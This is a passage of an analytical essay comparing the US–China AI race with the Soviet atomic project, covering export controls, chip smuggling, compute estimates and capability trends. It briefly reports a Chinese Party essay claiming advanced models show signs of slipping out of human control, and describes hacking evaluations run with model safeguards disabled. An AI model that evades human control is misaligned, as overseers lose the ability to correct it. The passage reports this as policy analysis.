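ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that let companies volunteer their models for up to a month of government vetting before release. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers to consider whether they now needed to check their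 users' nationality.

The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). They had lasted eighteen days, and Zafar reports that the department never explained them.

The US government can shut down a leading private model within hours without giving its reasons. Directing a company is much harder than stopping it. Stalin's Committee told factories what to make and by when, whereas the Commerce Department's directive only restricted who could use a model Anthropic had already built. It would not have helped anyone build a better one.

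Chinese officials could reasonably have drawn opposite lessons from the directive. If Washington can deny a model to every foreigner overnight, the model is partly a state asset, whoever owns the company. But the directive also cut off American customers and many of the people who work at one of America's best laboratories, which a government racing to AGI would hardly do on purpose.

### China's companies and the Chinese state

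China's leading models also come from competing companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes the arrangement with the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The government supplies what no single company could easily provide for itself. Planners treat power stations and data centres as one infrastructure, and since 2022 a national programme has moved computing to western provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, where land and electricity are cheap. Universities and schools train people for the industry, and official buying rules guarantee Chinese chipmakers a minimum of demand.

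Chinese provinces and cities compete to attract talent and invest in industries that Beijing favours, so a young AI company can often choose between several local governments eager to help it. Beria's Special Committee, by contrast, ran a single programme for a single customer.

Chinese state funding for AI is modest by American standards. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (some $8 billion). The four American companies now spend that much in about four days. The fund is only one of many public sources, and nobody has a good total for provincial and city spending. Private spending is also smaller. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on computing over three years. Amazon will spend four times that in 2026 alone. Apricitas finds that Chinese investment in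 software and information technology has grown by 20 per cent in a year, from a much lower base than America's.

In return, Beijing mainly wants AI to spread through the economy. According to VandeHei, the five-year plan it released in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and devotes a chapter to computing power. The government wants AI used across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. It has domestic reasons for this, since China's population has shrunk for four years in a row and its consumers spend too little. It hopes that robots and software can make up for missing workers. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China.

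A government can want all of that without caring about superintelligence, but much of what China is building would also serve a crash programme. VandeHei cites a forecast that China will add almost six times as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. Soviet engineers had to build most of their atomic industry after Stalin made his decision. If Xi Jinping made a similar decision, China would already have the power supply, many of the data centres and several companies that know how to train a good model, although it would be short of advanced chips. China could therefore start later relative to its rival than the Soviet Union did, and lose less by waiting.

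### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not yet racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in Chinese leaders' public statements or actions to suggest a plan to reach superintelligence first. They quote the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and the paper compares them with earlier interest groups that had inside information and stood to gain from exaggerating a foreign threat. Rendall and colleagues doubt that even the US government is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

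The point about controls has weakened since June, when Washington imposed export controls on models themselves, though only for eighteen days. The lobbying is a reason to distrust the people who describe a race, but their claims could be true even if companies profit from them. The Chinese government's actions are better evidence than American companies' claims about it. Its tolerance of open-weight releases and its reluctance to let laboratories buy American chips still suggest that it is not sprinting toward AGI.

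The contrary signs come mostly from companies. At a state-backed technology forum in Beijing in March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI models, told policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year and that a practical way to achieve it was already in sight. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, connects this with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then designs a better one still. The first country or company to achieve this might leave the others behind. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had gone further in September 2025, when he named superintelligence as Alibaba's ultimate goal.

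Luo and Wu may well believe their predictions, but both also have investors to impress, and Chinese executives gain as much from an exciting prediction as American ones do. Luo's appearance at a state-backed forum shows that officials have heard the idea from someone they have reason to take seriously, but not that the government agrees with it.

The Communist Party's own publications have also begun to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main journal of theory, carried an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. According to the essay, the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement, might threaten humanity's survival. VandeHei's claim two months earlier that Chinese leaders were not much troubled by the idea of rogue AI ending humanity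 now looks too simple.

The essay's implications for a race are ambiguous. Leaders who fear losing control of superintelligence have a reason not to rush towards it and to want an agreement with Washington. But governments that think superintelligence is science fiction won't race towards it either, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to think this. If Chinese leaders came to take superintelligence seriously, disbelief would stop holding them back, as it stopped holding Stalin back after Hiroshima.

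On balance, some Chinese companies are racing towards superintelligence and their government is probably not. It supports the companies, wants their products widely used and watches them closely, but there is no public sign that it has chosen one laboratory, given it priority access to the country's chips and told the others to wait. A small secret programme probably exists, but a large one would have to take researchers and chips from companies that are short of both, and somebody would probably notice.

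### What a national project would add

American companies are already racing, so a national AGI project matters here for how much more it would alarm Chinese leaders than what they see now. The money alone might add little. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, a national project would cost about $130 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four largest companies already plan to spend. Only the trillions that Aschenbrenner expects from Congress would change the scale of the effort.

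Merging competing laboratories could matter more than giving them more money, because they duplicate each other's work and split the available compute. If five laboratories with equal shares of the compute merged, the combined laboratory could put five times as much into a single training run as any one of them could before, without buying more chips. A rival that had kept pace with each of them might suddenly fall far behind.

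An American state project would most change what Chinese leaders could infer about US intentions. They can still treat a company's model, such as Mythos, partly as a commercial matter, and Chinese users can get access to some American models by buying it or going through intermediaries. A state project would probably end that access and leave Chinese leaders little reason to see the work as commercial.

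China might respond by merging its own companies, which would not necessarily speed up its AI development. A merger would let one laboratory use chips that are now spread among many, but it would also end the competition that has produced several strong Chinese models in quick succession. The AI Now Institute's doubt about national monopolies applies to Chinese ones as well. Stalin didn't face this trade-off because the Soviet Union had no competing bomb companies.

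A national project could plausibly reduce racing, at least inside the United States. Chow reports that in June 2026 Anthropic was calling for the world to have the option of pausing AI development. Anthropic has still kept releasing better models, as have its competitors. A company that stopped alone would lose customers and staff to the others within months, and might not slow AI progress at all. A merged project would have no American competitors to worry about, so its leaders could slow down whenever they were willing to let China catch up.

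That last condition limits how cautious a project could be. China is about half a year behind on most public measures, so a pause of that length would use up the whole American lead unless China paused too. The project would also have to include or restrain every other American company that might take the lead. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and merging the three or four best American laboratories would leave most of the others free to continue. The government would then have replaced a race between companies with a race between states, which has fewer competitors but no investors or courts able to stop it.

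The US government could slow AI companies without owning them. It could make the voluntary vetting that Trump introduced in June compulsory, so that every American developer had to wait the same length of time before a release. Anthropic objected to the June directive but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open legal process. Such rules would mean that each company lost less ground by being careful, because its competitors would have to be careful too. They would also alarm China less than a state laboratory would, since they restrict American AI instead of accelerating it. The rules would need to cover training as well as release, or the companies would keep racing to develop models they hadn't released.

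Rules on release and training would not stop theft, however. If Aschenbrenner is right that private companies can't protect their models, security is the best argument for a government project. But that security would also add to China's alarm. Chinese officials could not easily tell a project meant to prevent theft from one meant to win the race, since both would closely guard the best American models.

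## Uranium then, chips now

A rival needs materials as well as knowledge, and the leader in a race might hold it back by withholding the materials. More than a year before it tested a bomb, the United States tried to create a chokepoint for uranium, meaning a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny the product to others. Even so, lists of the ways AI differs from the bomb often include chokepoints.

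### The attempt to corner uranium

In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy as much of the world's uranium as they could. General Groves, its chairman, wanted to control the world market in uranium ore and had unusual freedom to do it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). *Manhattan Project feed materials program* reports that Groves paid $37.5 million into an account exempt from the usual auditing, and that in 1944 alone the Trust bought about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide ore from the Belgian Congo.

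By the end of the war the two governments controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, according to Ord. In a secret letter that December, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) put the Trust nations' share at 97 per cent of the output of all the countries then producing uranium.

The same letter contained the reasons the monopoly would fail. Groves wrote that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible. A country that ignored the cost could also develop large low-grade deposits over ten years or more, and the Trust nations had only 35 per cent of those. The rest were in Russia and Argentina. He thought the Soviet Union probably couldn't use its deposits "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", but less than two months later Stalin told Kurchatov not to worry about expense.

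### How long the Americans thought they had

Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. President Truman thought it would never build one, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Groves seems to have based his prediction more on the weakness of Soviet industry than on his faith in the uranium monopoly. He grew more confident as he heard American industrialists testify about how hard the work had been.

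In June 1948, General Leslie Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb in under a decade even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. As War on the Rocks recounts, he noted that one uranium-enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had needed 12,000 construction drawings. The Soviets tested a bomb fourteen months after his article. Soviet spies had supplied something close to the blueprints, and Soviet engineers started with plutonium, so they did not have to copy Oak Ridge first.

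American intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb much sooner than Groves did, but they relied more heavily on the shortage of ore. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on a more precise but less accurate estimate, with mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. They repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

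The analysts could not see inside the Soviet programme, so they concentrated on what they thought they could measure. Prewar geological surveys showed little good uranium in the Soviet Union. The best ore under American control was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent. Western governments had also restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium, and the analysts assumed the restrictions were working. They thought the shortage of ore cancelled out whatever the Soviet Union had gained from spies and German scientists.

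Evidence against this view came in December 1946, when an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was making half a ton of distilled calcium a day and sending it east. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and shipping papers later showed three railway wagons of the calcium going to a uranium plant near Moscow.

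That much calcium could have produced 60 tons of uranium metal a month, more than enough for one bomb. In June 1947 the analysts reported that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors. But they had estimated that the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, too little for such a project, so they discounted the calcium and kept their ore estimate.

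The Soviet Union had found more ore than the analysts knew about. By 1946 it was mining usable deposits in the Urals, for which the analysts had no direct evidence. It took more from eastern Germany and from Czechoslovakia, where the mines at Joachimsthal had supplied the Nazis. Prisoners worked newly discovered deposits in Central Asia. Holloway, quoted in The New York Review of Books, writes that very few were freed even after serving their sentences.

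The Soviet Union was short of uranium for a time. According to Ord, Kurchatov said the uranium captured in Germany brought his first reactor forward by about a year. If the Red Army had not reached the German stocks, the American uranium monopoly could have delayed the first Soviet bomb test by perhaps a year, to 1950.

### How companies make an AI chip

The counterpart of uranium in AI is the advanced chip, which companies make in stages, starting with design. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. Designers also have to supply software that lets programmers use their chips efficiently. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is years ahead of Huawei's.

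The next stage is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. Chinese factories use an older generation of machines, which can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

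In fabrication, a factory turns wafers into working processors through hundreds of steps, some of which use such machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes processors for Nvidia, and SMIC makes them for Huawei. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's best current process fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's fits 113 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until 2030.

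A processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea are major suppliers. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, started producing HBM only recently and is about two generations behind. In the last stage, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks processors, memory and packaging separately because a shortage of any one can limit how many chips the industry can finish.

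### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them, and also covered some goods made abroad with American technology, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Most later rules dealt with ways around these controls.

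A year later the Bureau tightened the technical limits and began to require licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. In December 2024 it added controls on chipmaking equipment and put 140 more organisations on its list of restricted buyers (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). New limits on HBM also took effect that month, but Chinese firms had anticipated them and stockpiled more than 10 million stacks.

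The Trump administration then changed course repeatedly. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it relented. In December it announced it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that the computing power they sent to China would be no more than half of what they shipped to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

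None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in someone else's data centre. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Tang (2026) quotes a congressman's complaint that China could "access our tech through the cloud". In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences to buy advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026), but they could still rent them.

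A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 finally addressed chip rental. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, if they know that it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have ninety days to get a licence.

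The rule defines a significant amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit of compute, scores about 16,000. The threshold is therefore around 750 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a leading model.

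The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists two exceptions. American companies can still ship chips to their own data centres in the five countries if they file monthly reports, and a data centre can still serve Chinese shopping and social-media companies that use the chips to recommend products and posts. The second exception may be hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model.

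### How much compute China has

The table lists the main estimates of Chinese compute. Different kinds of chips are converted into the number of H100s with the same theoretical computing power.

| Measure | China | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Compute located in the country, from chips delivered since 2022 | About 10% of the world total | United States: 72% |
| Compute owned by companies at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Google alone: about 25% |
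| Chips produced in 2026 | Huawei: 0.88 million H100s | Nvidia: 23 million |
| Chips smuggled in by the end of 2025 | 0.66 million H100s | About a third of China's total |
| Chips that Chinese firms could be renting abroad | 0.67 to 9 million H100s | About 20 million sold worldwide since 2022 |

The first figure, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records and estimates of Chinese production. The second, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), is lower partly because it leaves out smuggled chips. By either figure, the United States has at least seven times as much compute as China.

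Huawei trails Nvidia by more in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, but its best chip has about half the computing power of an H100. Most of the 1.5 million use stockpiled foreign HBM or none, and only about 240,000 contain HBM made in China. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output might stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

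Nobody can measure chip smuggling directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100s' worth of chips disappeared from legitimate channels. Prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. At the demand end, journalists have counted dealers inside China and asked how much they sell. After allowing for undetected cases, Epoch AI puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

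Trade statistics also point to smuggling on this scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The estimate for rented chips is much less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives upper and lower bounds, and concludes mainly that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the answer. The upper bound is several times the compute inside China. It is very unlikely to be right, since American companies have been short of chips for their own use, but even 2 million rented chips would roughly double the compute Chinese developers can use.

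American officials could therefore repeat the mistake of 1947. Chips inside China, like ore inside the Soviet Union, are the easiest supply to measure, but counting them leaves out what the rival gets from elsewhere. If a strong Chinese model seemed to need more compute than its developer owned, that would be evidence comparable to the Bitterfeld calcium, and analysts would be wrong to explain it away.

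### Shortage and self-sufficiency

The controls have had two opposing effects. First, Chinese laboratories are short of compute. China has plenty of electricity, and TIME identifies chips as the main constraint on its AI. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will continue to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, whenever they can get them.

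Export controls may not explain all of China's chip shortage. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have fewer chips than those two companies even without the controls. But Chinese buyers pay smugglers' prices, which can be double the normal ones, and this suggests that the controls keep them from buying as many chips as they could afford.

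Export controls also give China more reason to make its own chips. Every sale that Washington forbids Nvidia to make is a possible sale for Huawei, which in 2025 overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI compute in China. Analysts also expect CXMT to increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Chinese laboratories that have to use Huawei's chips will help improve its software by finding faults, as Nvidia's users did with Nvidia's software.

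Lithography matters most for self-sufficiency. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government-backed project in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and the government was aiming for a working chip by 2028. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will be in use before 2030.

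This project resembles Stalin's more than any known Chinese government effort to build AGI does. It is secret, the state has given it high priority, and it has one technical goal that a foreign company has already shown to be possible. A refusal to sell seems to have driven it more than any display of American power. China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls, but the controls made that goal much more urgent.

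Relaxing the controls may no longer reverse this effect. After the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip again, the Chinese government restricted imports of it, apparently because it feared depending on an American supplier.

### How long a tenth of the compute would hold a rival back

A simple calculation shows roughly how long a chip shortage can delay a follower. Suppose the follower has one-tenth of the leader's compute, and better methods let both get six times as much from the same chips every year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025).

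Call the leader's present compute *C*, so that the follower has *C*/10. After *t* years of better methods, the follower's chips can do work that would take (*C*/10) × 6^*t* with today's methods. The follower reaches the leader's present level when this equals *C*:

6^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 6 = 2.303 / 1.792 ≈ 1.3 years.

The table gives the time in years for other gaps and other rates of progress. The last column assumes that the follower's own compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown at that rate since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

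| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 6-fold a year | 6-fold, and the follower's compute grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| One-twenty-fifth | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| One-hundredth | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

A chip embargo can greatly reduce a country's chip supply but delay it by only a few years. Huawei's output in 2026 is about one-twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and could be one-hundredth if it used only Chinese memory. If progress is sixfold a year, even a hundredfold compute disadvantage delays the follower by only 2.6 years, because each tenfold cut in compute adds 1.3 years.

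But the follower has only reached the leader's starting level, and the leader has since moved on. If the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its methods improve sixfold, its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A follower whose compute grows just as fast stays at one-tenth of the leader's level. It remains ln 10 / ln 15 years behind, or about ten months, which is somewhat longer than most measured lags between Chinese and American models. A follower that can't add any chips falls about four months further behind each year.

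The 1.3-year figure depends on several assumptions that could fail. One is that the follower gets every improvement in methods as soon as the leader does. If it learns of them six months late, it needs six months more. Another is that the improvements work equally well for a developer with few chips. Some may work only in very large training runs. Finding new improvements also takes compute for experiments, so a follower short of chips depends on the leader for ideas.

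A Chinese crash programme could shorten the time, because the calculation compares national totals but each model comes from one developer. If five American companies split American compute equally and China gave all of its compute to one laboratory, that laboratory would have half as much as each American company and would need less than five months to reach one company's present level. An American project that merged the five companies would restore the tenfold gap.

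The assumption most likely to fail is that a follower catches up with the leader once it has an equally good model. Developers need compute to run a model as well as to train it. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. That matters little if people use the copies to write emails, but a great deal if the copies do AI research. The leader would then use its extra chips to improve its methods faster, and could keep those improvements to itself. The follower might fall further behind every year, however well it used its own compute.

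### Why chips give more leverage than ore

Stalin had to get around the uranium monopoly only once, because a few hundred tons of uranium were enough for his first reactors and the plutonium in a finished bomb lasts for decades. A country cut off from new chips keeps the ones it has, but its share of the world's compute shrinks. If the rest of the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a fixed stock falls to 40 per cent of its original share after one year and 16 per cent after two. A country that smuggled in enough chips in 2025 would have to evade the controls again in 2026, on a larger scale, to keep up.

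Poor uranium ore is also a better substitute for good ore than a weak chip is for a strong one. With enough labour and acid, Soviet workers could turn ore containing 1 per cent uranium into the same metal that the Americans made from ore containing 50 per cent. China can partly make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, and Huawei plans to sell systems of up to 8,192 chips. But a shortage of HBM and advanced lithography machines limits how many chips China can make. Ignoring the cost was enough to defeat Groves, but it doesn't remove those limits quickly.

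Conquest would also help less with chips than it did with uranium. The Red Army occupied eastern Germany and got its uranium mines. An invasion of Taiwan might give China TSMC's factories, but they depend on machines, parts and materials from countries that would stop supplying them. Epoch AI estimates that China is already 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

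Chip controls have weaknesses that uranium controls didn't. A developer in Beijing can train a model remotely on chips in Malaysia, whereas the Soviets had to physically obtain uranium to use it. Better methods reduce the number of chips a given model needs, but no bomb design of the 1940s would have worked with a tenth of the plutonium. The controls also depend on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean cooperation, and on Washington keeping to one policy, which it hasn't done for even a year since 2024. Nvidia has great influence in Washington and a strong interest in selling to China, and Groves faced no comparable company.

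The leverage will also fade as Chinese factories improve, and the controls give China a reason to improve them faster. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei, the leverage will last until at least 2030, eight years after the first controls, whereas the uranium monopoly was failing within two years of its creation. But China might no longer be short of chips if a national AGI project ran well into the 2030s.

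## A bomb works or does not, while AI improves by degrees

A country has no bomb until it has made all the plutonium for one, but it can probably train a model almost as good as its rival's with nine-tenths of the compute. This difference partly determines how much a lead is worth and how a rival responds to it.

### Critical mass

Each fission in a lump of plutonium releases two or three neutrons. Some split other nuclei, some are absorbed without causing fission, and the rest escape through the surface. A small lump has a lot of surface for its volume, so most neutrons escape and any chain reaction dies out. The critical mass is the amount of material at which each fission causes, on average, one more.

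If each fission causes *m* more, one fission leads to *m*^*n* fissions in the *n*th round. With *m* at 0.9, the reaction has almost died out after 80 rounds. With *m* at 2, the eightieth round alone splits about 10^24 nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of plutonium. A round takes about ten billionths of a second, so the whole reaction is over in less than a millionth of a second. Engineers can also move the threshold by implosion, which squeezes a core that is safely below critical mass until its nuclei are close enough together for the reaction to run away.

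Similarly, the Soviet Union's reactor, chemical plant and hundreds of thousands of workers added nothing to its military power until August 1949, when its metallurgists had enough plutonium for a bomb.

Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that everyone on the project knew the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion, had worked. Researchers don't agree on how they would recognise AGI. Martin and Halina add that the bomb was a narrow problem, since physicists knew that enough of the right material in a small enough space would explode and had to work out how to pack it. The paper predates the rise of large language models, and developers now have a clearer recipe for better AI than it allowed for. But nobody knows how much further they would have to take that recipe before the result counted as AGI.

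### How big a jump the bomb was

The bomb is the standard example of sudden technological progress, but people who use it as an analogy for AI often confuse two jumps, which Grace (2015) separates in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. The first happens inside a single pile of uranium or plutonium, which goes from inert to violently reactive as it passes critical mass. The second was in the power of explosives. In 1940 nobody had made one twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful.

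AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures the second jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented. From gunpowder to the best chemical explosives of the early 1940s, power per kilogram had grown very slowly. At that rate, matching the Nagasaki bomb would have taken about 7,000 more years. Other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000 years. AI Impacts attributes the jump to atomic nuclei holding far more energy than chemical bonds, and thinks the chain reaction had little to do with it.

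At first, atomic bombs cost more than TNT for the same explosive power. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Spreading the development costs over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. This comparison slightly overstates the bomb's relative cost, because its price covers a finished weapon and the TNT price covers only the explosive. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares the cost per person killed, and finds that the wartime atomic bombs roughly matched ordinary firebombing even with the whole Manhattan Project included. By 1950, atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper on this measure.

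Fleets of American bombers could already burn down a city in 1945, and the atomic bomb let one aircraft do it. This shocked observers, but the bomb's effect on the military balance grew with the size of the arsenal, which was still tiny in 1947. So even the bomb improved its owner's position partly by degrees.

### Steady averages and sudden jumps in AI

AI progress looks smooth when researchers average over many tasks. Epoch AI's combined index, for example, has been rising by about 14 points a year. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model fails half of the time. To estimate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software.

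METR (2026) reported that the time horizon in its original data doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Progress has since been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an account of the November update, gives a doubling time of four months. It attributes that figure to the original chart, but the figure probably describes the more recent trend.

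The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated how long the rest would take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for such uncertainties. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent, but a plausible error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

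Progress on single tasks can be much more abrupt. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest hacking test, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but two later OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. A real target would be harder, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

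A smooth trend can produce a jump like this. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps in a row, like the simulated one that Kimi K3 could not finish, and one failure ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish the attack about 3 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent a step, it will finish 72 per cent of the time. If the failure rate halved every four months, the model would go from 90 to 99 per cent a step in about 13 months. Its reliability would improve steadily, but anyone counting only finished attacks would see a model that almost always failed become one that usually succeeded. Real attackers can retry a failed step, which changes the numbers but not the pattern.

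Some jumps are real departures from the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Mythos was less clearly a leap in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by twenty-one organisations rose sharply after it appeared, and in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to look for flaws, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

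Britain's institute also had to shorten its estimate of how long AI's hacking ability takes to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and that nobody could yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

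Measured in years of earlier progress, the atomic bomb's jump of 7,000 years was about 12,000 times as large as AI's seven months. This exaggerates the difference, because chemical explosives improved very little in a century, while AI improves a lot in seven months. But it does show that no advance in AI has yet departed from the earlier trend as sharply as the bomb did.

### What an eight-month lead is worth

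Suppose the follower is eight months behind, which is near the upper end of the estimates for Chinese models. (IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* gives seven months.) How much that gap matters depends on how capability grows.

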